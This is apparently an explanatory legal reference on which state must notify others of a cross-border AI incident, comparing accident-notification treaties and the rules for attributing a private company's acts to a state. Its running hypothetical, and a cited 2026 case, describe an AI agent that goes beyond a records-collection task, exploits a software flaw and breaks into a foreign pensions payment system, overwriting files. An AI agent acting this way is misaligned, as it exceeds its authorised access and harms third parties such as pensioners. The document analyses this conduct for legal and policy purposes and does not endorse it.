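# Which state must notify when an AI system's developer, host and victims are in different countries

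## Developer, host and affected states, and what a duty to notify is

In international law, a duty to notify is a state's obligation to tell another state, or an international body, about an event. Governments have accepted such duties for nuclear accidents, dangerous diseases and some industrial disasters, where the country in which the trouble starts often knows about it first. Artificial intelligence (AI) creates the same need for a warning. Unlike most industrial accidents, however, an AI incident can involve three countries, because a company can build a model in one, run it on computers in another and cause damage in a third. Each government may then have some reason to think that another should give the warning.

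The developer state is where the company that built the model is incorporated or has its main seat. The host state is where the computers that train or run the model are located. The affected state is where the harm occurs or is likely to occur.

### One incident, three governments

Suppose a company in State A trains a large language model and uses it to build an agent, a program that pursues a task over many steps, running code and sending requests over the internet without a person approving each step. The agent runs in a data centre in State B. The company asks it to collect some public records. The agent reaches a login page, finds a flaw in the software behind it, and gets into the payment system of State C's pensions agency. It overwrites some files, and the next morning the payments stop. Nobody in State A or State B intended this.

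Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports a similar real case, in which an agent of the US company OpenAI broke into an Australian Medicare data portal in June 2026 and the company emailed the responsible agency in September.

| Government | What it could know, and when | What it could do |
|---|---|---|
| State A (Developer state) | Nothing, until the company reports or somebody complains. The company's logs hold the fullest record of the agent's steps, but its staff may not read them for weeks. | Question the company, order it to keep its logs and halt the agent, prosecute. |
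| State B (Host state) | Probably nothing unprompted. The data centre's operator knows who rented the machines, and perhaps that they sent odd traffic. | Shut down or seize the servers, demand the customer records. |
| State C (Affected state) | Within hours, that payments have stopped. Tracing the intrusion to a data centre abroad could take days. That an AI agent did it may never come out unless the company speaks. | Disconnect and repair the system, warn pensioners, open an inquiry, ask the other two for help. |

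State C learns of the damage before the other states do, but it is the last to learn the cause. In the first hours, a rule obliging "whoever knows" to give warning would therefore require State C to notify, even though it is the one government that needs the warning.

Research on AI incidents finds the same split between those who see the cause and those who see the harm. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) proposed eight criteria for deciding when an AI incident calls for international coordination, and tested them on ten incidents and variants of them. In some cases the developer can observe the triggering event, such as a model helping someone with a weapon, but not the harm, which happens outside its systems. Gomez and colleagues think an alert should go out before harm is confirmed if the time to intervene is short, severe and irreversible harm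 is likely, and no single actor can see both the risk and its result. In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) add that the signals are scattered among partner companies, cloud providers and firms that build on the model. They cite an analysis of cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. In the pensions case, that person might well be a pensioner whose money hasn't arrived.

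### Who tells whom

News of the incident can travel along three routes, and it is easy to mistake traffic on one for traffic on another.

The company can report to its own or a foreign government, which this reference calls a company report. Most of the new AI laws deal with these reports. Under SB 53, for example, a 2025 California law on the most advanced models, developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The company can also write to the victim, who has a narrower and more urgent interest in knowing which security hole the agent used and whether it is still open. One government can also warn another, and only this kind of warning can fulfill a notification duty that one state owes another.

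In the pensions case, the victim is an agency of State C's government, so an email from the company to the agency does reach a government. But because the email comes from a company, States A and B may not know about it, and it does not discharge any duty to notify that they may have.

A duty to notify on one route does not create a duty on the next. Suppose the company complies with State A's reporting law, and State A's regulator now knows why pensioners in State C are without money. That kind of law does not oblige the regulator to warn State C. The company's duty to report comes from State A's law, but a duty on State A to warn State C would have to come from international law, through a treaty or a general rule that binds all states. State A's law might even forbid the regulator to pass on the company's business secrets.

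When legislators want a government to pass a company's notification across borders, they write a separate provision for it. NIS2, the European Union's cybersecurity directive, obliges companies in important sectors to notify a national response team or authority of significant incidents. *Complying with Cybersecurity Legislation* (2026) lists the duties of companies and member states in separate columns, and puts the cross-border step under member states. They must make sure that their "single points of contact", the offices that deal with other member states, receive the relevant information in due time. This provision would be unnecessary if the company's duty to notify already implied the government's.

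Conversely, a state could have a treaty duty to warn its neighbours but no law requiring its AI companies to report anything, so it would lack the information it must share.

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) divides a reporting duty into four elements: an addressee, a trigger, a timeframe and a consequence for silence. The EU's data protection regulation has all four for breaches of personal data, with a named authority, a 72-hour deadline and fines. The EU's AI Act lacks a fixed timeframe in its rule for the general-purpose models that carry the greatest risks. Their providers must report serious incidents to the European AI Office "without undue delay" or face fines.

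A duty between states needs a fifth element, which is to identify the state that must send the warning. A company reporting law does this almost automatically, because it applies to the company. Between states, this is the hard part because there are three candidates.

The event that triggers the duty also needs to be chosen carefully. Gomez and colleagues point out that the AI Act and SB 53 in most cases require notification only after actual harm. If a rule between states copied them, State A could stay silent after the agent had entered the pensions system but before it had overwritten a file, when a warning would be most useful to State C.

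### Jurisdiction, connecting factors, attribution and due diligence

Jurisdiction is a state's legal power to make and enforce rules over persons, places or conduct. Here, State A has jurisdiction over the company, State B over the data centre, and State C over what happens to its pensions system. A state's power to make rules extends further than its power to enforce them. State C can pass a law about foreign AI companies, but it can't send inspectors into an office in State A without State A's consent.

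A connecting factor is a fact that ties a duty to a particular state. It could be the company's place of incorporation, the location of the servers, or the place of the damage. Much of the disagreement about which state must notify is about which of these factors a rule uses.

The best-known general definition comes from the International Law Commission, the UN body of lawyers that codifies and develops international law. Its *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001), which covers activities such as those of chemical plants, defines the "State of origin" as the state in whose territory, or otherwise under whose jurisdiction or control, the activity takes place. The Commission added that territory prevails when jurisdictions compete, which seems to favour State B. It also said that states with concurrent jurisdiction must each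 comply, so the duty could also fall on State A. Legal scholars who apply such ideas to AI tend to keep territory and jurisdiction as alternatives. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which argues from the right to life, holds that a state must address a cross-border threat "arising from its territory or subject to its jurisdiction".

Attribution is the legal step by which an act counts as the act of a state. In its articles on state responsibility, also from 2001, the International Law Commission rejected the idea that a state might answer for every company incorporated there. As a general rule, only the conduct of government organs and of people acting under their direction, instigation or control counts as the state's. So the break-in at the pensions agency is not State A's act merely because the company is based there.

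But a complaint about a missing warning does not depend on that. The International Law Commission (2001) treats omissions as conduct, just as it does actions. If a regulator knew and kept quiet, its silence is easy to attribute to State A because the regulator is part of the state. State C would still have to prove that State A owed it a warning.

Due diligence is a duty to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. If harm occurs, a state has breached this duty only if it failed to take those steps. The commentary on *State responsibility* gives the example of a crowd of private individuals seizing an embassy. The host government is not responsible for what the crowd did, but it is responsible if it failed to take the necessary steps to protect the building or to get it back. For hazardous activities, the International Law Commission counts a state's reasonable efforts to inform itself as part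 of due diligence, so a government that had arranged never to hear from its AI companies might struggle to call its ignorance reasonable.

### Why the roles blur

A chemical plant's operator, permit and leak are usually all in one place, so a rule that the state where the accident happened must notify gives a clear answer. The pensions case is harder, and the way companies actually run AI is more complicated still.

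Developers often rent their compute (the chips and data centres on which models train and run) from a cloud provider. The provider may be headquartered in a fourth country and may move work between data centres as demand shifts. Identical copies of the model can run in several countries at once. A single agent can also run in two places, with the model producing text in one data centre and a machine elsewhere executing the code. State B might have been the Host state for forty minutes, and no official there could have known. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), a paper on crimes that AI agents commit or help with, notes that agents "are not contained to any one location" and that a US developer may deploy them in the United Kingdom and elsewhere.

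The Developer state isn't always obvious either. A subsidiary in another country may sign the contracts, employ some of the engineers or hold the lease on the servers. A developer can also be incorporated in one state and have its main seat in another, in which case both states fit the definition.

Often a customer, not the developer, starts the agent. A business abroad may write the instructions, supply the passwords and keep its own records, while the developer in State A may have only a partial record of what happened. State A could then question the developer thoroughly and still not learn what the agent's task was.

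The scheme is hardest to apply when a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run a private copy that the developer can neither see nor switch off. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) gives the example of a firm in Southeast Asia that builds a medical advice chatbot on a US company's open model, and the chatbot gives out wrong information. Tran finds that the local firm's liability is fairly clear but the foreign provider's is unsettled. Tran is writing about who pays, but the same supply chain also affects who knows about the harm. If the servers and the patients are in the firm's country, the Host state and the Affected state are the same, and the Developer state knows the least. A rule that made the Developer state give the warning would then put the duty on a government with nothing to report.

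### No treaty settles it

As of December 2026, no general treaty establishes which state must warn the others about an AI incident. The nearest thing to a general AI treaty is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence. GPPi's *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2026) calls it the first binding international treaty on AI and identifies gaps worldwide in both preventing and mitigating harm. *Western Powers Sign AI Treaty*, a news summary of the convention, lists duties to assess systems for risk before release, to shut down or otherwise mitigate systems that risk violating human rights, and to notify individuals when they are interacting with an AI system. It lists no duty to warn another government. An essay at Just Security urges the major economies to make agreements on notifying each other of AI incidents, which suggests that they have not yet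 done so.

The sources that bear on this question differ greatly in legal weight. The accident treaties are binding, but they cover things like nuclear reactors and chemical plants, so they apply to AI only by analogy. General international law binds every state and in principle covers AI, but it is so broad that competent lawyers could disagree about what it requires of State B. Government statements about cyberspace help to interpret it, because in them states explain how they read the general rules when the source of harm is a server. National and EU laws on AI incidents are binding, though mostly on companies, while proposals are not binding on anyone. The incidents of 2026 show what companies and governments do, but they are limited evidence of a legal duty, because a government may pass on a warning out of courtesy without accepting that it was obliged to.

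Some sources are hard to classify as either "binding" or "analogy". The International Law Commission's articles on prevention are a draft by experts, but they restate some principles that already bind states. They also cover only harm that an activity causes through its "physical consequences", which plainly includes a cloud of chlorine drifting over a border but may not include overwritten files in a pensions system.

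## What existing accident treaties say about which state must notify

Governments have agreed on which state must give warning when a reactor leaks, a chemical plant explodes, an epidemic starts or an aircraft crashes. None of these agreements covers an AI agent that breaks into a pensions system, but they show how governments choose that state, and that they haven't always made the same choice.

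### Chernobyl and the Early Notification Convention

Reactor 4 at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on Saturday 26 April 1986. The Soviet government did not warn other countries. On Monday morning a worker set off a radiation monitor at the Forsmark nuclear power station in Sweden, about 1,100 kilometres away, and staff at first suspected a leak at their own plant. Once they had ruled that out, Swedish officials used the wind direction to trace the radiation to the Soviet Union and asked Moscow about it. That evening the Soviet news agency TASS issued a statement of a few sentences.

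Sweden was in roughly the same position as State C in the pensions case, able to measure the harm but not explain it. But Sweden had much more evidence of the source than the victim of an intrusion through rented servers would have, because fallout travels on winds that meteorologists can trace backwards and its mix of isotopes points to a reactor.

Five months later, governments adopted the International Atomic Energy Agency's (IAEA's) *Convention on early notification of a nuclear accident* (1986). Article 1 covers accidents in the nuclear operations of a state party or of "persons or legal entities under its jurisdiction or ...". It applies only if radioactive material has escaped or is likely to, and the release has crossed or may cross a border and could affect safety in another state. Article 2 requires "the State Party referred to in that article" to "forthwith notify" the IAEA and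 the states that are or may be physically affected.

Two states can fit that description at once. Suppose a company incorporated in State A runs a reactor in State B. State B has jurisdiction over the site, and State A has jurisdiction over the company, which is a legal entity. The Convention has no rule for choosing between them, unlike the International Law Commission's articles on prevention, which give priority to the state with territorial jurisdiction. The Convention also covers facilities well beyond national territory, including the radioactive power sources of spacecraft and "any nuclear reactor wherever located", such as a ship's reactor on the high seas.

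State A could answer that the words about persons and legal entities are only there to cover private plants as well as government ones. Article 2 also refers to a single "State Party", so the drafters may have had only one notifying state in mind. The companion treaty on emergency assistance is some evidence against State A. In the text that Université Laval reproduces, that treaty refers to accidents originating within a state's "territory, jurisdiction or control". The drafters evidently knew how to mention territory separately, and they left it out of Article 1. This is not conclusive, but the wording favours a duty on both states.

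An AI treaty with the same wording would therefore require State A to notify because of the company and State B to notify because of the data centre. Both duties would begin as soon as a release was likely.

A government may know little in the first hours after an accident, so the Convention requires the notifying state to pass on only the data "then available" to it, which can include an assumed cause. The state must keep a contact point open around the clock, and so must the IAEA, which relays the notice to other governments. Article 3 permits states to give notice of accidents outside the list of facilities, which omits nuclear weapons, but does not require it.

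### The "Party of origin" for industrial accidents

The *Convention on the Transboundary Effects of Industrial Accidents* (United Nations Economic Commission for Europe [UNECE], 2013) is the current text of a 1992 treaty on chemical plants and other sites that hold dangerous substances. It places the duty to notify on the "Party of origin", meaning "any Party or Parties under whose jurisdiction an industrial accident occurs" or could occur. If an accident, or the imminent threat of one, could have serious effects across a border, the party of origin must ensure that the affected parties are notified without delay.

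The words "or Parties" allow for more than one state of origin. Even so, State A could avoid obligations under this treaty more easily than under the nuclear one, because the definitions treat jurisdiction more or less as a place. They refer to serious effects "within the jurisdiction" of one party that result from an accident "occurring within the jurisdiction" of another. A leak from a tank occurs where the tank is, whoever owns it. If the same words covered AI, State B would be the natural state to give notice, and State A would have a fairly strong argument that the accident had happened elsewhere.

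Much of the treaty deals with what governments must do before an accident. The party of origin must identify its hazardous sites and inform any neighbouring state that could be affected by an accident there. It must require operators to show that they work safely, and it must give those neighbours what they need for their own emergency plans. Each party keeps a single contact point for accident notices running at all times. According to UNECE, the parties accepted a common notification system at their first meeting, in 2000. With these preparations, the duty officer should already know what hazardous substances a site holds and whom to contact when an accident happens.

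This preparation is hard to copy for AI because an agent with internet access can reach a computer in almost any country, whereas a chemical plant's neighbours stay the same. State B could not have listed State C's pensions agency in advance as a likely victim.

The treaty would be hard to extend to AI software. Governments can agree to treat an unlisted activity as hazardous, but the definition of an industrial accident still requires hazardous substances. The treaty also excludes oil spills at sea and accidental releases of genetically modified organisms. For both of these, governments have written duties to notify that depend on what a state knows.

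### Duties that start with knowledge

Article 198 of the 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea requires a state that becomes aware that pollution has damaged the marine environment, or is about to, to immediately notify the other states it thinks likely to suffer and the competent international organisations. This duty applies wherever the spill began and whichever flag the ship flies. If a Danish patrol aircraft sees oil drifting from a Liberian tanker towards the German coast, Denmark must notify Germany.

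In the pensions case, a rule like this would bind State A as soon as the company told it what had happened. It would also bind a fourth country whose cyber agency had noticed the traffic by chance. If State C's investigators found that the agent had also entered a hospital network in State D, State C would have to tell State D.

Under Article 198, the less a government looks for accidents, the fewer it has to report. To fix this, the article would need a second duty to make reasonable efforts to find out about them.

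Article 17 of the Convention on Biological Diversity's *The Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety* sets the notification duty for modified organisms. It applies when a party "knows of an occurrence under its jurisdiction" that leads, or may lead, to a living modified organism crossing a border unintentionally, with likely harm to biodiversity. As soon as it knows, the party must take "appropriate measures to notify" the states that are or could be affected, an information exchange called the Biosafety Clearing-House and, where appropriate, international organisations. The Biosafety Clearing-House's *Unintentional Transboundary Movements and Emergency Measures* describes the article as a duty to consult those states as well as notify them.

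Article 17 requires a state to notify only if it knows of the occurrence and has jurisdiction over it. A government that notices its neighbour's modified crop spreading into a third country therefore has no duty to notify under Article 17, although it would have to warn of its neighbour's oil slick under Article 198. In the pensions case, State A and State B could both have jurisdiction over the occurrence, as they could under the nuclear treaty, so which of them had to notify would depend on what each knew. That would usually be State A, since the developer is more likely to report to its own government than to the government of the country where it rents machines.

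In one respect, a modified organism is a closer parallel to AI than a chemical is, because it can multiply after it crosses the border and the state it came from can't recall it. The same is true of a model whose weights somebody has copied abroad. In both cases, a rough warning on the first day may be more useful than a thorough one a month later.

### Epidemics at home and abroad

The International Health Regulations, which the World Health Organization (WHO) administers, have one notification rule for events on a state's own territory and another for risks the state detects elsewhere.

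Under Article 6 of the International Health Regulations, each state assesses health events within its territory, using a decision procedure in an annex. If an event may constitute a public health emergency of international concern, the state must notify WHO within 24 hours of assessing the information, so a slow assessment can delay the notice without breaching the deadline. Under Article 9, a state that receives evidence of a risk outside its territory must inform WHO within 24 hours "as far as practicable", but only if the risk appears in exported or imported cases, disease-carrying animals or insects, or contaminated goods.

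Member states amended the Regulations in 2024, and the new text took effect on 19 September 2025. WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024), which marks every change, shows that the rule about which state must notify stayed the same. Two nearby provisions became firmer. A state that lacks the information to decide whether an event needs notification now "should" keep WHO advised, rather than "may". And if a state turns down WHO's offer to help assess an outbreak, WHO "should" now share what it knows with other governments when the size of the risk justifies it.

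The United States and some other states rejected the amendments. Four states that had refused an earlier package got a later start date, in September 2026. Before that date, WHO's *International Health Regulations* listed 182 of the 196 states parties as bound by the amended text. The others still had the same territorial duty under the older version.

Article 6 gives an odd result in the pensions case. A disease usually appears in the country from which it may spread, so the first country harmed is also the source of the danger. In an AI incident, these can be different countries. If the stopped payments are the "event", State C has to notify. States A and B would have to report only under a version of Article 9, once they have evidence of a risk abroad.

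State C would benefit more from the part of the Regulations that lets WHO start asking questions. WHO may act on reports from unofficial sources and ask the state concerned to verify them, and Article 10 gives that state 24 hours to send a first reply and whatever information it has. An AI body with the same power could put State C's question to every government that hosts a large developer, without knowing which company was involved. One drawback is that WHO generally has to keep a state's own notice from other governments until certain conditions are met, such as a declared emergency or confirmed international spread.

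### Aviation, where the roles are already split

An aircraft that crashes in one country may have been designed in a second, assembled in a third, registered in a fourth and leased to an airline in a fifth. Aviation officials have handled such cases for decades, and their rules are the closest existing model for AI.

Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention of 1944, the treaty that set up the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), gives each state a role according to its connection with the aircraft or the accident. The current edition is ICAO's *Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2024).

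| Role in Annex 13 | What gives a state the role | Its part in notification | Counterpart in the pensions case |
|---|---|---|---|
| State of Occurrence | The accident or incident happens on its territory | Sends the first notice to the states in the next four rows, and to ICAO for larger aircraft and jets | State C, if the stopped payments are the accident |
| State of Registry | The aircraft is on its register | Sends the notice when it opens the investigation itself, for example after a crash at home or on the high seas | None, as AI agents have no nationality |
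| State of the Operator | The operator's principal place of business is there | Supplies information; can take over the registry state's functions for a leased aircraft | State A, or a customer's state if a customer ran the agent |
| State of Design | It has jurisdiction over the organisation responsible for the design | Supplies information | State A |
| State of Manufacture | It has jurisdiction over the organisation responsible for final assembly | Supplies information | State A, or the state of another firm that adapted the model |
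| A state whose facilities or services the aircraft used | The use of those facilities or services | Gives investigators what it knows; has no part in the first notice | State B |

For aircraft accidents, State C, where the harm occurs, must first notify State A, where the product came from. This makes sense because the wreckage is in State C and has a registration mark on it, which the notice is meant to include along with the serial number. This direction may seem backwards for AI because overwritten pension files have no registration mark, so State C might not know which state to notify.

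The next step would suit State C much better. Once State C's notice arrives, the states of registry, operator, design and manufacture must reply with any relevant information they have about the aircraft and crew "as soon as possible". They may also send representatives to join the investigation, with full access to the evidence. States whose citizens were killed or seriously injured may send only an expert, who can visit the site and follow the investigation's progress.

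If the state of occurrence is unaware of a serious incident, or of a lesser one that calls for investigation, the state of registry or of the operator must notify that state and the states of design and manufacture. For example, a crew might narrowly avoid a collision in foreign airspace, fly home and report it to the airline. The airline's government may then hear of it before any other. State A would be in much the same position if the developer found a break-in while reading its own logs, and a similar rule would require State A to tell State C. In both cases, the rule works only if the company reports to its government.

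This back-up rule doesn't extend to accidents, presumably because a state is unlikely to overlook a crash on its own soil. An AI treaty would need the rule for accidents too, because State C may see the damage without seeing its cause.

Annex 13 also covers serious incidents, which are near misses that differ from accidents "only in the result". To tell a serious incident from a minor one, ICAO's guidance has investigators ask whether the event could credibly have become an accident, then look at the defences that remained, ignoring any that failed. By this test, it would probably be a serious incident if an agent entered the pensions system and could overwrite files, but not if it got past the login page and still faced several working barriers. State C would hear of the first case before it lost any data, which most current AI reporting laws would not ensure.

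Two other features make it easier for a government to share information. The state of occurrence may not delay its notice because details are missing, and it sends the rest later. The sole purpose of the investigation is to prevent further accidents, and any proceedings about blame or liability are kept separate. State A might answer State C's questions more freely on those terms than if each answer could be used in a lawsuit against its most valuable company.

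ICAO added these roles in stages. The Annex dates from 1951, and an amendment of 1965 added the rights and duties of the state of manufacture, after ICAO's assembly had urged governments to notify that state. An amendment of 1978 dealt with leased aircraft, because the state of registry and the state of the operator were by then often different countries. ICAO responded to leasing by defining another role and tying it to the operator's principal place of business. Renting compute has similarly separated the company that runs an AI model from the country where the machines are.

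The latest change to Annex 13, which took effect on 26 November 2026, extended it to certified remotely piloted aircraft. The pilot of such an aircraft may be at a control station in another country, which is roughly aviation's closest parallel to State B's data centre. ICAO created no separate role for the state where the control station is located. The accident still "occurs" where the aircraft comes down, and the state with the control station mainly provides information.

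Annex 13 is weaker than an ordinary treaty article because governments commit to follow its standards but may depart from them if they tell ICAO about the difference. They may not depart from the few duties that the Chicago Convention itself imposes after certain accidents, which include holding an inquiry, admitting observers from the state of registry and sending that state the findings. The Convention itself does not require governments to notify the states of design and manufacture, so they may depart from that duty if they tell ICAO.

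### The connecting factors side by side

The last column of this table shows which state would have to notify in the pensions case if governments copied each rule for AI.

| Rule | Connecting factor | Who receives the notice | When | Who would notify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early Notification Convention, Articles 1 and 2 | Facilities or activities of the state, or of persons and companies under its jurisdiction or control | States that are or may be physically affected, and the IAEA | "Forthwith" | A and B |
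| Industrial Accidents Convention, Article 10 | Jurisdiction where the accident occurs | Affected parties | Without delay, including for an imminent threat | Most naturally B |
| Law of the Sea Convention, Article 198 | Awareness of the danger | States likely to suffer, and competent organisations | Immediately | Any state that knows, usually A first |
| Cartagena Protocol, Article 17 | Knowledge, plus jurisdiction over the occurrence | Affected and potentially affected states, and the Biosafety Clearing-House | As soon as the state knows | A or B, once it knows |
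| International Health Regulations, Article 6 | Territory where the event occurs | WHO | Within 24 hours of assessment | C |
| International Health Regulations, Article 9 | Evidence of a risk outside the state's territory | WHO | Within 24 hours, as far as practicable | A or B, once it has evidence |
| Annex 13, main rule | Territory where the accident or incident occurs | States of registry, operator, design and manufacture; ICAO for larger aircraft and jets | With a minimum of delay | C |
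| Annex 13, back-up rule for incidents | Registration, or the operator's place of business | States of occurrence, design and manufacture | No separate deadline | A |

Territory is the most common factor, but it points to State B in one treaty and State C in two others, depending on whether the "accident" is the agent's activity on the servers or the damage it causes elsewhere. If an AI agreement said only "the state where the incident occurs", states would have to argue during an incident over which state that meant. The treaties reach the company's home state through its jurisdiction over legal entities, what it knows, or a role such as operator or designer, but none makes incorporation alone the test.

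None of these treaties requires anyone to give warning of an AI incident as such, but they would apply if an AI system caused an accident of a kind they already cover. If an AI agent opened the wrong valve at a chemical plant and a toxic cloud drifted over the border, the state where the plant stands would have to notify its neighbours, just as it would if an engineer had made the mistake. The developer's state would have no duty under the Industrial Accidents Convention merely because the software came from there. The treaties also bind only the states that join them, and the United States, home to several of the leading developers, has never joined the Law of the Sea Convention or the Cartagena Protocol.

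### Late, missing and misleading notices

Notices that arrive on time rarely make the news, so the well-known cases lean towards failure and can't tell anyone how often states comply.

In the autumn of 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive isotope, in the air. The IAEA asked governments whether they knew of a source, and none acknowledged one. Wind patterns and measurements pointed to the southern Urals, where Russia's Mayak plant reprocesses nuclear fuel. Rosatom, the Russian state company that runs the plant, denied responsibility.

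Even if the release came from Mayak, Russia may not have broken the Early Notification Convention, because the Convention requires notice only of releases that could matter for safety in another state, and the concentrations over Europe were too low to endanger health there. The state that must send the notice is also the first to judge whether a release meets this threshold, and it has an obvious reason to decide that it doesn't. A dispute can go to arbitration or the International Court of Justice only after consultations that can last up to a year, and states may opt out of both.

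In January 2020, Iranian forces shot down a Ukrainian airliner near Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. Iran promptly sent formal notice under Annex 13 to the United States, the state of design and manufacture, although the two countries had no diplomatic relations and had come close to war that week. But for three days, Iranian officials publicly blamed the crash on a technical fault.

The Health Regulations allowed WHO to act at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic on a notice that was not addressed to it. On 31 December 2019, WHO's office in China found a public notice from the Wuhan health authorities about cases of pneumonia. WHO asked the Chinese authorities for information on 1 January 2020. They supplied it on 3 January, although Article 10 allows only 24 hours, and WHO had no penalty to impose for the delay.

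## When a state is responsible for a private company's acts

In January 2020, WHO waited two days for an answer about Wuhan. The delay was clearly attributable to China, because health authorities are part of the Chinese state. The agent that broke into State C's pensions agency, however, belonged to a private company, so State C can hold State A responsible only if international law attributes the break-in to State A.

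State C has good reason to try to attribute the company's acts to a state, because international law mostly binds states and may give State C no claim against the company. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* finds, for instance, that human rights law does not yet oblige private actors to take precautions against existential threats from AI. Attribution can also decide whether the break-in was unlawful. According to Lawfare, a website on law and security, the African Union considers "any unauthorized access by a State" to computer infrastructure in another state unlawful. On this view, State C could complain even if the break-in had caused no damage, but it would have to show that a state had gained the access.

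### State organs and public powers

The International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility contain the rules for attributing acts to a state. Courts and governments generally accept the articles, which are not a treaty, as customary law, which binds all states. Five of the articles could matter for an AI company.

Article 4 makes the conduct of any state organ an act of the state. Organs include ministries, courts, armies and regulators, at national or local level. A private laboratory isn't an organ, but an organ can run the laboratory's model. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) applies Article 4 to that case and concludes that the state is responsible for the system it deploys, regardless of what carried out the individual action. Autonomy makes it harder to decide which person is to blame, but that is a separate question from whether the state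 is responsible. If State A's intelligence service had been running the agent, State C would only need to prove that fact to attribute the break-in to State A.

State A could not avoid responsibility by showing that the service had exceeded its orders. Article 7 attributes an organ's official conduct to the state even when the organ disobeys instructions. The Commission's example is the Caire case, in which two Mexican officers failed to extort money from a French national, then took him to a barracks and shot him. Mexico was responsible because the men had used their position as officers.

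Article 5 covers bodies that are not state organs but are empowered by law to exercise some governmental authority. A railway company with its own police acts for the state when those police arrest someone, but not when it sells tickets. If State A's law let an AI company decide visa applications with its model, the refusals would be State A's acts. If the same company's agent collected public records for a commercial project, that would still be a private act. The Commission calls this category narrow because the law must specifically confer the public power. Selling software to a ministry does not meet that condition.

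### Instructions and effective control

Article 8 is the most likely basis for attributing a private laboratory's conduct to a state. It applies if the people involved were following the state's instructions, or if the state was directing or controlling what they did. Much depends on how much control is enough, and the leading cases on that question arose from two wars.

In the 1980s the United States financed, trained and armed the contras, rebels who were fighting Nicaragua's government. Nicaragua argued that this support made the contras' abuses American acts. The International Court of Justice rejected that argument in its 1986 *Nicaragua* judgment, finding that heavy subsidies, and even general control over a force that depended on them, were not enough. Nicaragua would have had to prove that the United States had "effective control" of the operations in which the abuses took place.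 The United States was still responsible for its own conduct, including its support for the contras.

In 1999, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia preferred a looser test. It asked whether a state had "overall control" of an armed group, meaning that the state helped plan and supervise the group's operations as well as paying for them. But the tribunal was deciding whether a war was international, not whether a state was responsible for a particular crime.

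The International Court of Justice returned to the question in the *Bosnian Genocide* case of 2007. Bosnian Serb forces had killed more than 7,000 men and boys at Srebrenica in 1995, and Bosnia wanted the Court to attribute the killings to Serbia. The Court first found that the forces did not depend so completely on Serbia that they were merely its instrument, so it did not treat them as an organ of the Serbian state. It then found that Bosnia had not proved that Serbia gave instructions or exercised effective control "in respect of each operation in which the alleged violations occurred". The Court rejected overall control as a test of responsibility because that test stretched the link between a state and the conduct too far.

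For an AI laboratory, the "operation" would most naturally be the run in which the agent did the damage. State C would have to connect State A's officials to that run, and evidence that the company is close to the government would not be enough. A claim based on funding alone would probably fail even the looser test, which also requires the state to take part in planning and supervision.

The word "instructions" is hard to apply to AI agents because they choose many of their own steps. Under the Commission's commentary, a state that gives lawful instructions does not generally take on the risk that someone will carry them out unlawfully, so a court should ask whether the unlawful act was incidental to the mission or clearly went beyond it. If an official asks a laboratory to collect published statistics and its agent breaks into a payment system, the break-in looks well beyond the mission.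 If the official asks for unpublished payment records and doesn't care how the agent gets them, the same break-in looks incidental. Many cases will fall between these two. But where the state has effective control of the operation itself, it is responsible for the conduct even if the agent ignored a particular instruction.

### Conduct that a state adopts

Under Article 11, a state can become responsible for conduct after it has begun or ended by acknowledging it and adopting it as its own. When militants seized the US embassy in Tehran in November 1979, Iran was at first responsible only for failing to stop them. Then Ayatollah Khomeini announced that the occupation would continue, and other Iranian authorities endorsed the policy. The International Court of Justice held that the continuing occupation had become an act of the Iranian state.

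Approval alone is usually not enough to make a state responsible for a private company's act. If a minister in State A called the pensions break-in impressive, or conceded that it had happened, State A would not have adopted it as its own. It could do so by announcing that it was keeping the agent's access to the pensions system and would use it to put pressure on State C. The effect of an apology with an offer of compensation is less clear. The Commission says a state may accept responsibility for conduct it deeply regretted, but the acceptance must be unequivocal, so a foreign ministry could express regret and offer money while denying that the act was the state's.

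### Licences, subsidies, export controls and contracts

Under Article 8, a government's link to an AI company counts towards control only if it bears on the conduct that caused the harm. Licensing a company, funding it and buying from it don't amount to control just because a government does all three.

| Link with the government | Enough by itself? | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Licence to train or release a model | No. Granting the licence is the state's act, but using it is the company's. | Officials dictate how the company carries out the harmful run. |
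| Subsidy or cheap compute | No. Much heavier support failed in *Nicaragua*. | The money pays for a particular operation that officials direct. |
| Export controls | No. The power to stop a company is not control of everything it does. | The government's own order causes the harm. |
| Government contract | Usually not. | The contract orders the harmful operation, or a law gives the company public powers. |
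| Seat in a national programme | No. | Officials choose the target and supervise the run. |
| State ownership | No. The company remains legally separate. | The state uses its shares to bring about the particular result. |

In claims against Iran after its 1979 revolution, a tribunal declined to attribute a state oil company's seizure of property to Iran without proof that the state had used its ownership to direct the seizure. The tribunal did attribute a company's conduct to the state in other cases, where the state had used its control of the company to achieve a specific result.

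Export controls are the hardest of these links to classify, because they can give a government great power over a laboratory. MINT Research (2026), a research group that follows AI policy, describes two US House bills from July 2026 that would create emergency authority over the leading laboratories. Ted Lieu, one of the sponsors, said in a press release that the Commerce Department had already used an export law to shut down two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. A shutdown order like that is an act of the United States, so if it cut off a foreign hospital that relied on the models, the United States could not call the interruption a private matter. But the models' earlier conduct would not become American conduct simply because the department could have stopped it. The department's power is better evidence that the government could have prevented harm than that the conduct was its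 own.

### Two versions of the pensions case

Suppose State A has licensed the company, subsidised its data centre and bought its chatbot for every ministry, and the company's chief executive sits on the board of State A's national AI programme. An employee asks the company's agent to collect public records, and it breaks into the pensions system. Even if State C proved all of State A's links to the company, attribution would almost certainly fail. The company isn't an organ of State A, and collecting records for itself is not a use of public power. No official requested or supervised the run, and State A disowns the break-in when it finds out.

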